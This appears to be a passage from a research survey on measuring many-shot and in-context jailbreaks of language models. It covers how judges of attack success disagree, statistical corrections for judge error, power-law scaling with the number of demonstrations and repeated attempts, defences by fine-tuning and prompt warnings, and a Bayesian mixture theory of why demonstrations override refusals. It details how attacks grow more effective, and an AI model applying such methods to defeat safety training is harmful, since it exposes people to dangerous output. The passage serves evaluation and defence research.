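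The rubric could be partly responsible, since Huang and colleagues argue that the irrelevant text jailbreaks add to a response can distort StrongREJECT scores. But in a second experiment that did not use the rubric, Souly and colleagues applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and gave them to GPT-4o. Again, the jailbreaks that avoided more refusals tended to lower accuracy. However, some methods that used a second language model to rephrase the request still got useful answers.

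It's unclear how far this applies to harmful demonstrations. Souly and colleagues noticed the problem especially in jailbreaks that hide the request in an unusual encoding, whereas an in-context jailbreak test can leave the target request in plain words. Demonstrations might even help by showing what a full answer looks like, but a very long prompt could distract the model. A researcher could test this by placing the same demonstrations before MMLU questions.

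### Willingness and usefulness

Strict definitions of success can miss a failure of safety training. If a model tries to write malicious code and gets it wrong, it has still complied with the request. The attacker gains nothing this time, but a more capable model with the same weakness might write code that works. The attempt is what matters to someone who wants to know whether demonstrations can override refusals.

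Results from Huang and colleagues support this objection. Under their definition, smaller models sometimes had lower attack success rates than larger ones because they could not follow complicated jailbreak prompts and gave incoherent or irrelevant responses. Someone who saw only the success rates could mistake this lack of ability for resistance.

Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting willingness and usefulness separately. Suppose one model complies with 80% of requests and its answers have an average quality of 0.25, while another complies with 20% and gives perfect answers. Both have a mean StrongREJECT score of 0.20, but they fail in different ways. The rubric already records refusals separately, so reporting both figures takes no extra judging.

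The quality figure can still mislead, because it covers only the requests that a model answered. Demonstrations might lead a model to answer additional, harder requests, which would lower the average even if no individual answer got worse. To avoid this, a researcher can compare quality on only the requests that the model answered both with and without the demonstrations. Running the same prompts on a model without safety training, as Souly and colleagues did with Dolphin, also helps to separate the demonstrations' effect on answer quality from their effect on whether the model answers.

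### Cases peculiar to demonstrations

Harmful demonstrations can lead to responses that general-purpose judges may not have been designed for. The table shows how the five definitions treat some of them.

| Response | No refusal phrase | On topic and harmful in tone | Answers the harmful request | Specific, correct and usable help | Help beyond what the attacker had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a demonstration | Success | Only if it fits the target | Only if it fits the target | Only if it fits the target | Failure |
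| Has the right format but no content | Success | Depends on the wording | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Complies, then retracts | Usually failure | Depends on the wording | Success | Success if the help was good enough | Success if the help was also new |
| Answers yes to a personality question | Success | Usually failure | Failure, because the request is harmless | Failure | Failure |
| Insults a user who asked something harmless | Success | Success if on topic | Failure, because the request is harmless | Failure | Failure |

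An answer copied from a demonstration is usually irrelevant to the target request, so a judge that compares the answer with the request should reject it. But if the demonstration and the target are near-duplicates, the judge will count the copy as a success, because it isn't given the demonstrations and can't tell that the text was copied. Such a response doesn't help attackers who wrote the demonstrations, because they already had the text.

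Models also learn a format from demonstrations, so a model may copy their cheerful opening and numbered headings but write nothing under the headings. The rules of Chao and colleagues do not count this as a success, and StrongREJECT should score it near zero, but a judge may still get it wrong. Xu and colleagues found that when language-model judges disagreed with people, the judges had often relied on superficial cues such as "sure" or "here is a tutorial".

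When a model complies and then retracts, string matching usually finds the retraction and records a failed attack, although the attacker has already received the help. JailMeter should do better because it separates disclaimers from instructions before classifying the response. The StrongREJECT score is 0 if the rubric treats the response as a refusal, however detailed the instructions were, but could otherwise be close to 1.

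Personality questions need a separate criterion. Suppose the demonstrations show an assistant saying yes when asked whether it has unpleasant traits, and the target request asks about another such trait. A "yes" answers the question completely but gives nobody any help, and the question is not a harmful request. The sensible measure is how much more often the model claims the trait with the demonstrations than without them.

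Insults are the clearest case for judging tone. In the milder test by Anil and colleagues, the target is an ordinary question, and string matching would count even a civil answer as a success, so the measured rate would be near 100% with or without demonstrations. JailMeter would have a similar problem. Huang and colleagues ran it on good answers to 100 harmless instructions, and it labelled all of them successes, as the researchers intended. A moderation tool or a rater who looks for insults would suit this test better than a judge built to detect dangerous help.

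### Disagreement over the same responses

Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 responses, including 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Two of the judges were versions of Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model. The last column is calculated from the published error rates. The success rate based on the experts' labels is 37%.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Failures wrongly flagged | Successes missed | Success rate by this judge |
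|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 74% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 42% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 20% |

Other comparisons found even wider gaps. Gao tested four judges on 596 responses, 45% of which people had labelled as successes. The precision and recall figures imply that the HarmBench classifier labelled 53% of the responses as successes, while three small chat models labelled between 3% and 36%. Gao did not tune the chat models' instructions, so better wording might have improved their results.

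Of the responses that Huang and colleagues labelled, 22% were successful jailbreaks. The published figures imply a rate of about 8% by StrongREJECT and 35% by the HarmBench classifier. StrongREJECT's low figure may partly reflect its different definition of success. The judge from the JailbreakRadar benchmark, which tends to accept any affirmative response, would have given a rate of 92%. Another judge, from a study of jailbreaks with demonstrations, combined a search for refusal phrases with Llama Guard and found none of the successes. Its accuracy was still 77.88%, the same as always answering "no".

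Judges can also rank attacks differently. Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks, then ranked the jailbreaks used on GPT-3.5 Turbo by average score. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.85 for the StrongREJECT rubric and 0.82 for the HarmBench classifier. For string matching it was −0.39, so attacks that scored higher on string matching tended to get lower ratings from people. String matching also overestimated scores by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for each of the other two methods.

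In a more favorable comparison, Xu and colleagues found that success rates measured by automated judges differed from the human rate by 0.34 to 11.66 percentage points. But the overall rate can be nearly right even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because false alarms and misses cancel out.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic result. It tested four judges against human labels, and many judges did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. When requests contained no jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. However, the researchers labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals that any judge can recognise, so accuracy would probably be higher in a complete test.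 The result still matters for comparisons between attacks, which often depend on the difficult cases.

Combining judges does not reliably correct their errors. In tests by Ran and colleagues, a vote among five judges was slightly less accurate than the best single judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found cases in which judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

A newer or larger judge model does not always make a rubric more accurate. When Huang and colleagues ran the StrongREJECT rubric with GPT-5.1 as the judge, its precision and recall fell to zero on their data. JailMeter's F1 score fell from 93.88% with GPT-4o mini to 81.29% with the larger GPT-4o. A researcher who names only the rubric therefore leaves out the judge model, which can change the result.

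### Correcting for judge error

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a low success rate. Suppose 5% of responses are real successes, and the judge catches 95% of successes but wrongly flags 10% of failures. If p is the true rate, s the share of successes caught and f the share of failures wrongly flagged, then

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p) = 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.1425

The judge's measured success rate is 14.25%, nearly three times the true rate, and two-thirds of the responses it flags come from failed jailbreak attempts. The measured rate would be 10% even if no attempts succeeded.

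A researcher who knows s and f can solve the equation for p:

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f) = (0.1425 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.05

Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* use a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision. In the example, precision is one-third and the corrected rate is 4.75%. This is slightly too low because it leaves out the successes that the judge missed. As Gao acknowledges, the underestimate is much worse for a judge with low recall. Dividing the result by recall corrects the underestimate.

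Precision also depends on how common successes are. The same judge would have a precision of about 90% on a set in which half the responses are successes. Multiplying 14.25% by that figure gives 12.9%, still far from 5%. Researchers therefore can't apply a precision measured on a balanced validation set to a test where successes are rare.

The correction that uses s and f avoids this problem, but those rates can also differ between tests. String matching wrongly flagged 64.2% of failures in the set used by Chao and colleagues and 23% in a set of 100 responses described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. One likely reason is that the first set contained many harmless requests, which models answer without any refusal phrase. Small errors in f matter when p is low. If f were 12% in the example but the researcher assumed 10%, the corrected rate would be 7.2% instead of 5%.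 Estimating f to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take nearly 900 human-labelled failures.

The correction also magnifies random error. With 100 responses, the 95% confidence interval around the corrected rate of 5% would extend about eight points in either direction, even if s and f were known exactly. The calculation can also produce a negative rate. The error grows as s and f get closer together. If they are equal, the formula divides by zero, because a judge that flags successes and failures equally often gives no information about the true rate.

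Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. Suppose a researcher tries each request ten times and counts it as a success if the judge flags any response. If all ten attempts actually fail, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of failed attempts independently, there is a 65% chance that it flags at least one. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples many responses had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards.

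Some judge error cancels out in a comparison of results with and without demonstrations, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. If the judge flags 95% of real successes and 10% of failures, a true rise from 0% to 5% would appear as a rise from 10% to 14.25%, which overstates both rates but slightly understates the difference. However, demonstrations may change how a model fails. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10% of plain refusals and 20% of empty responses that follow the demonstrations' format. If the demonstrations turn every refusal into such a response, the reported rate will double from 10% to 20% without a single real success. To detect this, researchers need people to label a random sample of responses from each condition, including ones the judge did not flag.

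## How results depend on the number of examples and attempts

A success rate applies to only one set-up, even if the judge makes no mistakes. The same model can look safe with five demonstrations and unsafe with twenty, as GPT-4 did in the test by Wei and colleagues, and a request that fails once may succeed on the fiftieth try. Two models with the same rate in one set-up can also have very different rates in another. Researchers therefore need two curves, one showing how success depends on the number of demonstrations, n, and one showing how it depends on the number of attempts at each request, N. Adding demonstrations changes the probability that an attempt succeeds, while repeating an attempt gives the attacker more chances without changing that probability.

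### From 5 demonstrations to 256

In 2024, Anil and colleagues measured how the attack's success rate changed with the number of demonstrations, using up to hundreds of them and testing mostly on Claude 2.0. The tasks were harmful requests on subjects such as weapons and disinformation, yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and ordinary questions that a jailbroken model answers with insults. On insults and on violent and deceitful content, the attack did not work at all with 5 demonstrations but worked consistently with 256. On harmful requests, the success rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

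"Many-shot Jailbreaking" compared models from different developers only on the personality questions. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give the harmful answers. That number is specific to short questions with one-word answers, so it doesn't show how many demonstrations it would take to make the same models follow harmful instructions.

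Newer models also show the upward trend. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* reports that success rose with every increase in the number of demonstrations on all seven models tested. Chen and colleagues found lower rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but these also rose, reaching 10.7% and 12.1% with 256 demonstrations. In contrast, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations. A researcher who tests only the longest prompt can therefore miss the highest success rate.

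### The fitted curve

Anil and colleagues found that the average negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer followed a power law:

average of −log P(harmful answer | n demonstrations) = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve at the start. At n = 1 the formula gives C + K, so a high C means the harmful answer is unlikely after one demonstration. Anil and colleagues call C the intercept and treat it as a measure of zero-shot behaviour, although the formula has no finite value at n = 0. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls as demonstrations are added. K is the level the curve approaches as n grows. The probability of the harmful answer approaches 100% if K is 0 and about 10% if K is 2.3.

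When K is 0, the curve is a straight line with slope −α on a log-log plot, which makes the effect of changing the test or the model easy to see. For example, when Anil and colleagues changed the two speakers' labels in the dialogue, the line moved up or down but its slope stayed about the same.

Suppose that K = 0, α = 0.3 and C = 4.6. After one demonstration the harmful answer has a probability of 1%, and after 128 it has a probability of 34%. Now suppose that a developer raises C by half, to 6.9. The probability after one demonstration falls to 0.1%, a tenth of what it was. To bring the curve back to its old level, an attacker has to multiply the number of demonstrations by

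1.5^(1/α) = 1.5^(1/0.3) ≈ 3.9

The attacker now needs about 494 demonstrations instead of 128 to reach 34%. This is a large obstacle if the context window holds only 200 demonstrations, but a minor one if it holds thousands. If the developer had instead left C at 4.6 and halved α to 0.15, the attacker would need 128², or 16,384, demonstrations.

### What the log-likelihood leaves out

Anil and colleagues used log-likelihoods because they can reveal changes in the probability of answers too rare to show up in samples. However, each log-likelihood scores only one response. This hardly matters for a yes-or-no question, which has only one harmful answer, but it matters a great deal for longer answers. In the plots for the insult task, the negative log-likelihood is mostly above 100. With natural logarithms, a value of 100 means that the model would produce that exact insult about four times in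 10⁴⁴ attempts. Yet Claude 2.0 insulted users almost every time when it had enough demonstrations, because it could produce many other insults. The curve shows whether harmful answers of a certain kind are becoming more likely, but it can't be converted into a success rate.

The curve can also fall because the model picks up the style of the answers in the demonstrations, even if it is no more likely to comply. In most of the experiments, the scored answers came from the same source as those answers, so learning their style raises the probability the model assigns to the scored answers.

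Two sets of requests can have the same average negative log-likelihood but different attack success rates. If every harmful answer has a probability of 1%, the average negative log-likelihood is 4.6. If half of the answers have a probability of 10% and half have 0.1%, the average is also 4.6, but an attacker who samples answers succeeds five times as often, because the average probability is 5.05%. Researchers therefore need both log-likelihoods and sampled success rates for each request.

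### Training against the attack

The fitted curve can be used to judge defences. A defence that only raises C delays the attack, whereas one that brings α close to 0 or raises K can stop it at any length. Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised C, which made harmful answers less likely without demonstrations, but neither lowered α or changed K significantly.

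Anil and colleagues then trained models specifically against the attack. The training data contained prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, each followed by a harmless response, and the tests used up to 30 demonstrations. Again C rose and α stayed nearly the same. Reinforcement learning on prompts with up to ten demonstrations gave a similar result in a smaller version of Claude 2.0. They concluded that none of this training offered a lasting solution, but left open that a different kind might.

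Anil and colleagues also tested two defences that change the prompt instead of the model, using 205 demonstrations and requests about deception. The attack success rate fell from 61% to 54% with refusal demonstrations at the start of the prompt, and to 2% with plain-language warnings before and after the prompt. The difference may come partly from position, since Chen and colleagues later found that a refusal demonstration works far better at the end of a prompt than at the start. The result at 205 demonstrations doesn't show whether the warnings flattened the curve or only shifted it. Anil and colleagues also did not measure how the warnings affected ordinary use.

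*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion about training. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were attack prompts that contained 8 to 65 demonstrations and ended with a refusal or a civil answer. Others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, meant to preserve the model's other abilities. Half of the attack prompts used invented labels for the speakers, as an attacker might if the model's host removed the standard ones.

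The paper then measured the slope on four data sets with up to 48 demonstrations. The slope is the change in the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood per token each time the number of demonstrations doubles, so a slope of zero means that demonstrations have no effect. On one set of harmful requests, the fine-tuned model's slope was still negative, at −0.011. On the other three sets it was 0.010, 0.002 and 0.001, so extra demonstrations no longer made the harmful answer more likely.

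Sampled answers also improved after fine-tuning. With the longest prompts, two language-model judges rated 54% to 79% of the original model's answers to harmful requests as appropriate, and 96% to 99% of the fine-tuned model's. On the insult task, the original model answered appropriately 98% of the time without demonstrations, 58% with four and 3% to 4% with 48. After fine-tuning, the rate with 48 demonstrations was 97% to 100%.

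The fine-tuned model did as well as the original on a task that it could learn only from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. But in long, ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's answer in 52% to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* attributes its success to the training examples with invented labels, without which the model did not generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length may be another reason. The paper's training prompts were as long as its test prompts, so its flat curves don't show what happens at greater lengths. The prompts also had to fit in 8,192 tokens, although Chen and colleagues ran the same base model with up to 256 demonstrations. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to ten demonstrations and tested with three times as many, so the two results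 may be compatible.

For the data set where the slope stayed negative, the paper projects that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 (2⁸) demonstrations. The projection is sensitive to small errors. Extending the line from the last measured point, using the slopes at the two ends of the reported confidence interval, gives a range of about 240 to 480 demonstrations.

The slope alone is also a poor guide to behaviour, because a curve can fall steeply and still end at a level where the model refuses. With invented speaker labels in place of the standard ones, the original model had a slope of −0.022 on that same set of harmful requests and −0.013 on the insults. Yet the judges rated 99% of its answers to the harmful requests as appropriate, and only 27% to 46% of its answers on the insult task.

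The main later evidence comes from Chen and colleagues. With their refusal demonstration at the end of the prompt, success rates stayed at or below about 4% on four models from 32 to 256 demonstrations, a longer range than *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* covered. But they measured only sampled success and did not fit an exponent, and a harmful answer can become steadily more likely while the success rate stays near zero. The two studies show that defences can flatten the curve over the lengths tested, but not that it stays flat in a window of a million tokens.

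### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The success rate by request is the average of this quantity over all the requests. It depends on how p varies between requests, which the rate for a single attempt doesn't show. In each row of this table, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average:

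| Probability of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 2% for half of the requests, 0% for the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 100% for one request in 100, 0% for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

After ten attempts, the results for the models in the first two rows are still too close for most tests to distinguish. After 1,000 attempts, one model has failed on nearly every request and the other on only half.

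Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found a real case of this kind. They tested two defences for Gemma 2 9B on 100 requests, with 100 attempts at each. One defence, in which the model assesses a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts. The other, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%, so it let through about 20 times as many attacks. But an attacker with 100 attempts got a harmful answer to 12 of the requests despite the self-assessment, and to 10 despite the classifier. The classifier's failures were more concentrated, with many attempts succeeding on the same few requests.

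### The most resistant requests

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the probability that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. The average over a benchmark often falls much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using jailbreak data on 159 HarmBench requests. After N attempts, the attacker has probably succeeded on requests where p is well above 1/N and failed on those where p is well below it. Most of the requests that have failed every time have a p below about 1% after 100 attempts, and below about 0.01% after 10,000. How fast the average keeps falling depends on how many requests have such small values of p.

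Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, for large N, the share of surviving requests falls as a power law,

surviving share ≈ A × N^(−b)

if the number of requests with probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is close to zero. Under mild conditions, the converse is also true. A small b means that many requests are extremely resistant, so the curve falls slowly. Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law, and this account explains the exception. Within the number of attempts allowed, the attack succeeded on every request, so there was no group of highly resistant ones to slow the curve.

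If the power law holds, a researcher can predict the result of many attempts from a few. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate b from the number of successes on each request. They then extend the curve from the measured number of attempts, N₀, to a larger number:

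surviving share at N = surviving share at N₀ × (N₀ / N)^b

Suppose that 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and b is 0.4. The predicted share after 1,000 attempts is 0.40 × 0.1^0.4, or about 16%, which means a success rate of 84%. (Feng and colleagues remark that a smaller exponent means faster growth in risk, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

In tests on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true success probability p, was off by 12.04 points on average. It sets p to 0 for any request on which the first 100 attempts all failed, so it predicts that every later attempt on that request will fail too.

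The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Feng and colleagues compared random changes to a request's letters with suffixes written by a specially trained model. On GPT-4.1 mini, the suffixes succeeded more often on the first attempt, but the random changes were ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the success rates were 75% for the suffixes and 93% for the random changes.

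In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. Biroli made up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each of 400 AdvBench requests and measured b at different points on the curve. It rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, whereas under a power law it would settle at a constant value. Biroli argues that log p roughly follows a bell curve, which leaves fewer extremely resistant requests than a beta distribution does.

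On two Qwen models, Biroli's formula, fitted to 100 altered versions of each request, predicted the surviving share for up to 10,000 versions and was typically off by a factor of 1.2. The method of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. Feng and colleagues extended their curves only tenfold, while Biroli extended them a hundredfold, so the two studies disagree less than it may seem. For one of the Qwen models, the methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. A power law may therefore be good enough for short extrapolations but misleading for long ones.

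After enough attempts, the curve also comes to depend mostly on the hardest request in the benchmark. If a benchmark has ten requests, nine with p = 10% and one with p = 0.1%, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded on the nine after 100 attempts at each. From then on, the curve depends almost entirely on the tenth request, whose chance of resisting every attempt falls exponentially. Biroli saw the same pattern in subsets of the AdvBench requests, where the change to exponential behavior came later in larger subsets. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) had reported a change from slow polynomial growth to exponential growth and attributed it to adversarial text injected into the prompt. Biroli thinks the exponential growth is consistent with the limited size of the data sets. Researchers could check by repeating the test with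 more requests, since a change caused by the injected text should occur after the same number of attempts regardless of the data set's size.

The number of attempts needed for the attack to succeed on every request depends heavily on which classifier judges the responses. With IBM's Granite Guardian as the judge, the attack on one Qwen model had succeeded on every request after about 100 attempts. With the HarmBench classifier, it had still failed on some requests after all 10,000 attempts, and the fitted curve predicted the last success at about 20,000. People who checked the flagged responses agreed with 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of the HarmBench classifier's.

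None of these studies of repeated attempts measured in-context jailbreaks. The formula for N attempts applies to any attack whose attempts are independent, but researchers would still have to measure how p varies between requests when the prompt contains demonstrations. Demonstrations might raise p for requests that were already easy to jailbreak and leave it near zero for the most resistant ones. With more attempts, the average success rate would then rise quickly at first and then level off.

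A benchmark's curve at high N also depends on the most resistant requests, whereas a developer with millions of users cares more about the first serious failure, which will probably come from one of the least resistant requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) showed in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the highest failure probabilities in a sample of queries grow predictably with the size of the sample. They used this to forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

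### Reporting the curves

A researcher who has made 100 attempts at each request does not need new ones to find the success rate for ten. If s of the M stored attempts succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N contains at least one success is

1 − (number of ways to choose N of the M − s failures) / (number of ways to choose N of the M attempts)

With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in N = 10 attempts is 19.1%. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out that this estimate is unbiased but can't be calculated when N is larger than the number of stored attempts.

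Kazdan and colleagues also warn against the common practice of fitting a straight line through the resulting points on logarithmic scales. The points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. In tests on jailbreak, mathematics and programming data, such lines often predicted success rates above 100%. They instead fit a distribution to the counts of successes and give extra attempts to the requests with the fewest successes, because those requests determine the rest of the curve.

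In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, each longer prompt contained the previous one plus one more demonstration. This makes it easier to see the shape of the curve as the number of demonstrations grows, because the earlier demonstrations stay the same. But an unusual demonstration near the start affects every later point, so 25 points on the curve give much less information than 25 independent measurements.

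Repeated attempts must also differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their attacks always produced the same prompt and the model always chose the most likely token, so all 100 attempts were identical. They reran the whole experiment with tokens sampled at random. To check for this problem, they recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to a request by the number of attempts. The result should be close to 1, unless a defence gives the same standard refusal each time.

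In an in-context jailbreak test, a new attempt could mean a new response to the same prompt, the same demonstrations in a new order, or new demonstrations. The success rate can change differently with the number of attempts in each case. If one order of demonstrations rarely gets the model to comply with a request, sampling more responses with that order may achieve little, while a new order might succeed on the first try. A report should therefore state what changed between attempts.

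The requests and the orderings are separate sources of uncertainty, and an interval should account for both. The bootstrap is one way to do this. The researcher draws a new set of requests at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then draws at random from the orderings used for each request, and recalculates the entire curve. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the values at each point form the interval. Zhang and colleagues resampled both requests and attempts, and for one measured rate of 22% on 100 requests, they got an interval of 11% to 27%. If every request used the same few lists of demonstrations, the researcher should resample whole lists, because a bad list affects all the requests.

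Forecasts also need intervals, and Feng and colleagues give a formula for computing them from the uncertainty in b. In the earlier example, if b has a standard error of 0.05, the predicted success rate of 84% has an interval of about 80% to 87%. This interval is too narrow because the formula leaves out uncertainty in the success rate at 100 attempts.

Adding requests or attempts reduces the error. When Feng and colleagues cut the number of requests from 159 to 40, the average error of their forecasts rose from 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points. Requests that never produce a harmful response have to stay in the analysis, recorded with the number of attempts made. Biroli found that dropping the requests with too few successes to measure individually would have roughly doubled Llama 3.1 8B's typical estimated probability of a harmful response per attempt, from 6% to 13%.

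The last thing to report is how much computing the attacker uses. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four types of attack by this measure and finds that success rises quickly at first and then levels off. For in-context jailbreaks, the number of attempts is a poor measure of computing, because one prompt of 70,000 tokens contains as much text as 1,400 prompts of 50 tokens. An attacker with a fixed number of tokens has to choose between a few long prompts and many short ones. A researcher can show which is more dangerous for a given model with a table of success rates by number of demonstrations and number of attempts, giving the total tokens and an interval for each cell.

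## Whether the tests measure learning from examples

Adding harmful demonstrations to a prompt shows the model an assistant complying with harmful requests, but it also makes the prompt longer, adds dangerous topics and puts more text between the system message and the target request. Any of these changes could make a refusal less likely, so a rise in attack success is evidence of in-context learning only if the model is responding to the compliance in the demonstrations.

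### The case that they do

The argument that these tests measure in-context learning has three premises: jailbreaks succeed more often as the number of harmful demonstrations rises, performance on harmless tasks follows the same kind of curve, and a simple theory of in-context learning predicts the result.

It is well established that demonstrations raise the success rate of jailbreaks, and they still do so in recent models. In the text-based tests of *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, 12 demonstrations raised the rate from 11% to 47% for GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 51% for Gemini 3.5.

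For the second premise, Anil and colleagues measured in-context learning on six harmless benchmarks, including TriviaQA and a logic test. As they added demonstrations, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer followed a power law, as it did for harmful answers. They also derived power laws from a simplified model of induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. They call the shared curve "some evidence" of a shared mechanism. That caution seems right, because different processes can produce curves of the same shape. Kim and colleagues add that negative log-likelihood tends to fall as a context gets longer. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell steadily while the attack success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range.

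The third premise relies on a Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which a model starts with some probability for each possible task and revises it after every example. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) turned this account into a formula that fitted GPT-2 models as accurately as existing formulas did. They then trained models to suppress a behaviour and used examples to bring it back. The formula accurately predicted the conditions under which the behaviour returned. Wei and colleagues had already applied a simpler version of the idea to jailbreaks.

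### The mixture theorem

Wei and colleagues treat a safety-trained model as a mixture of two imaginary models, a harmful one, P_H, and a safe one, P_S. The probability of any text s is

P(s) = λ × P_H(s) + (1 − λ) × P_S(s)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the probability of the harmful component before the model reads any demonstrations. Safety training makes λ small, but Wei and colleagues assume λ never reaches zero.

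Each harmful demonstration is evidence that the harmful component is writing the assistant's answers. Suppose an answer is e^Δ times as likely under the harmful component as under the safe one. By Bayes' rule, reading that answer multiplies the odds of the harmful component by e^Δ. After k such demonstrations, the odds are

λ / (1 − λ) × e^(kΔ)

These odds grow exponentially, so even a very small λ offers limited protection. To state the theorem, Wei and colleagues give every answer a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. The model's average harmfulness on the target request comes within ε of the harmful component's average if

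k ≥ (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)) / Δ

Here k is the number of harmful demonstrations, λ is the starting weight of the harmful component, and ε is the largest gap in harmfulness that the attacker will accept. Δ is a lower limit on the evidence in each demonstration, measured as the log of the ratio between the answer's two probabilities. The ln 2 comes from an approximation in the proof.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and Δ = 2, so each demonstration multiplies the odds of the harmful component by at least 7.4. If λ = 0.001, the right-hand side is 4.95, so 5 demonstrations are enough. They raise the odds from about 1 in 1,000 to about 22 to 1. If safety training makes λ a thousand times smaller, at 0.000001, the attacker needs only 9 demonstrations.

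The same theorem covers refusal demonstrations, with 1 − λ in place of λ. With λ = 0.001, the right-hand side is 1.50, so 2 refusals are enough to bring the model within 0.1 of the safe component. Fewer demonstrations are needed for refusal because the model already favours the safe component.

The theory also gives a rough prediction for prompts that mix refusals and harmful demonstrations. If a refusal carries as much evidence as a harmful demonstration, two refusals and ten harmful demonstrations should have the same effect as eight harmful ones. In the Vicuna test by Wei and colleagues, that mixture had a success rate of 56%, between the 45% for five harmful demonstrations alone and the 87% for ten.

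That is only weak support, because almost any rising curve would be compatible with the theorem. The theorem gives a number of demonstrations that is sufficient, but a particular model may need fewer, and Wei and colleagues did not measure λ or Δ for any model.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that both components give every request the same probability, so only the answers provide evidence. It also assumes that every demonstrated answer favours the harmful component by at least Δ. Real prompts may break both assumptions. For example, a long run of harmful requests may make a model more likely to refuse, whatever the answers are.

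The most important assumption is that neither component is itself affected by context:

P_H(a | d, q) = P_H(a | q) and P_S(a | d, q) = P_S(a | q)

The theorem assumes that once the model is in one of the two modes, its answer a to a request q does not depend on the earlier demonstrations d. Under this assumption, context can change behaviour only by shifting the balance between the modes, so a very long prompt can't make the safe mode worse at refusing. The theorem therefore can't show that demonstrations work as evidence, because it already assumes this.

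The assumption also implies that the order of the demonstrations should not matter, because multiplying the odds by the same numbers in a different order gives the same result. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, found that order did matter when they mixed 32 harmful demonstrations with 32 benign ones, in which an assistant helpfully answers a harmless request. Putting the harmful ones last instead of first raised compliance with harmful target requests by about 35 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B, 19 for Llama 3.1 8B and 13 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

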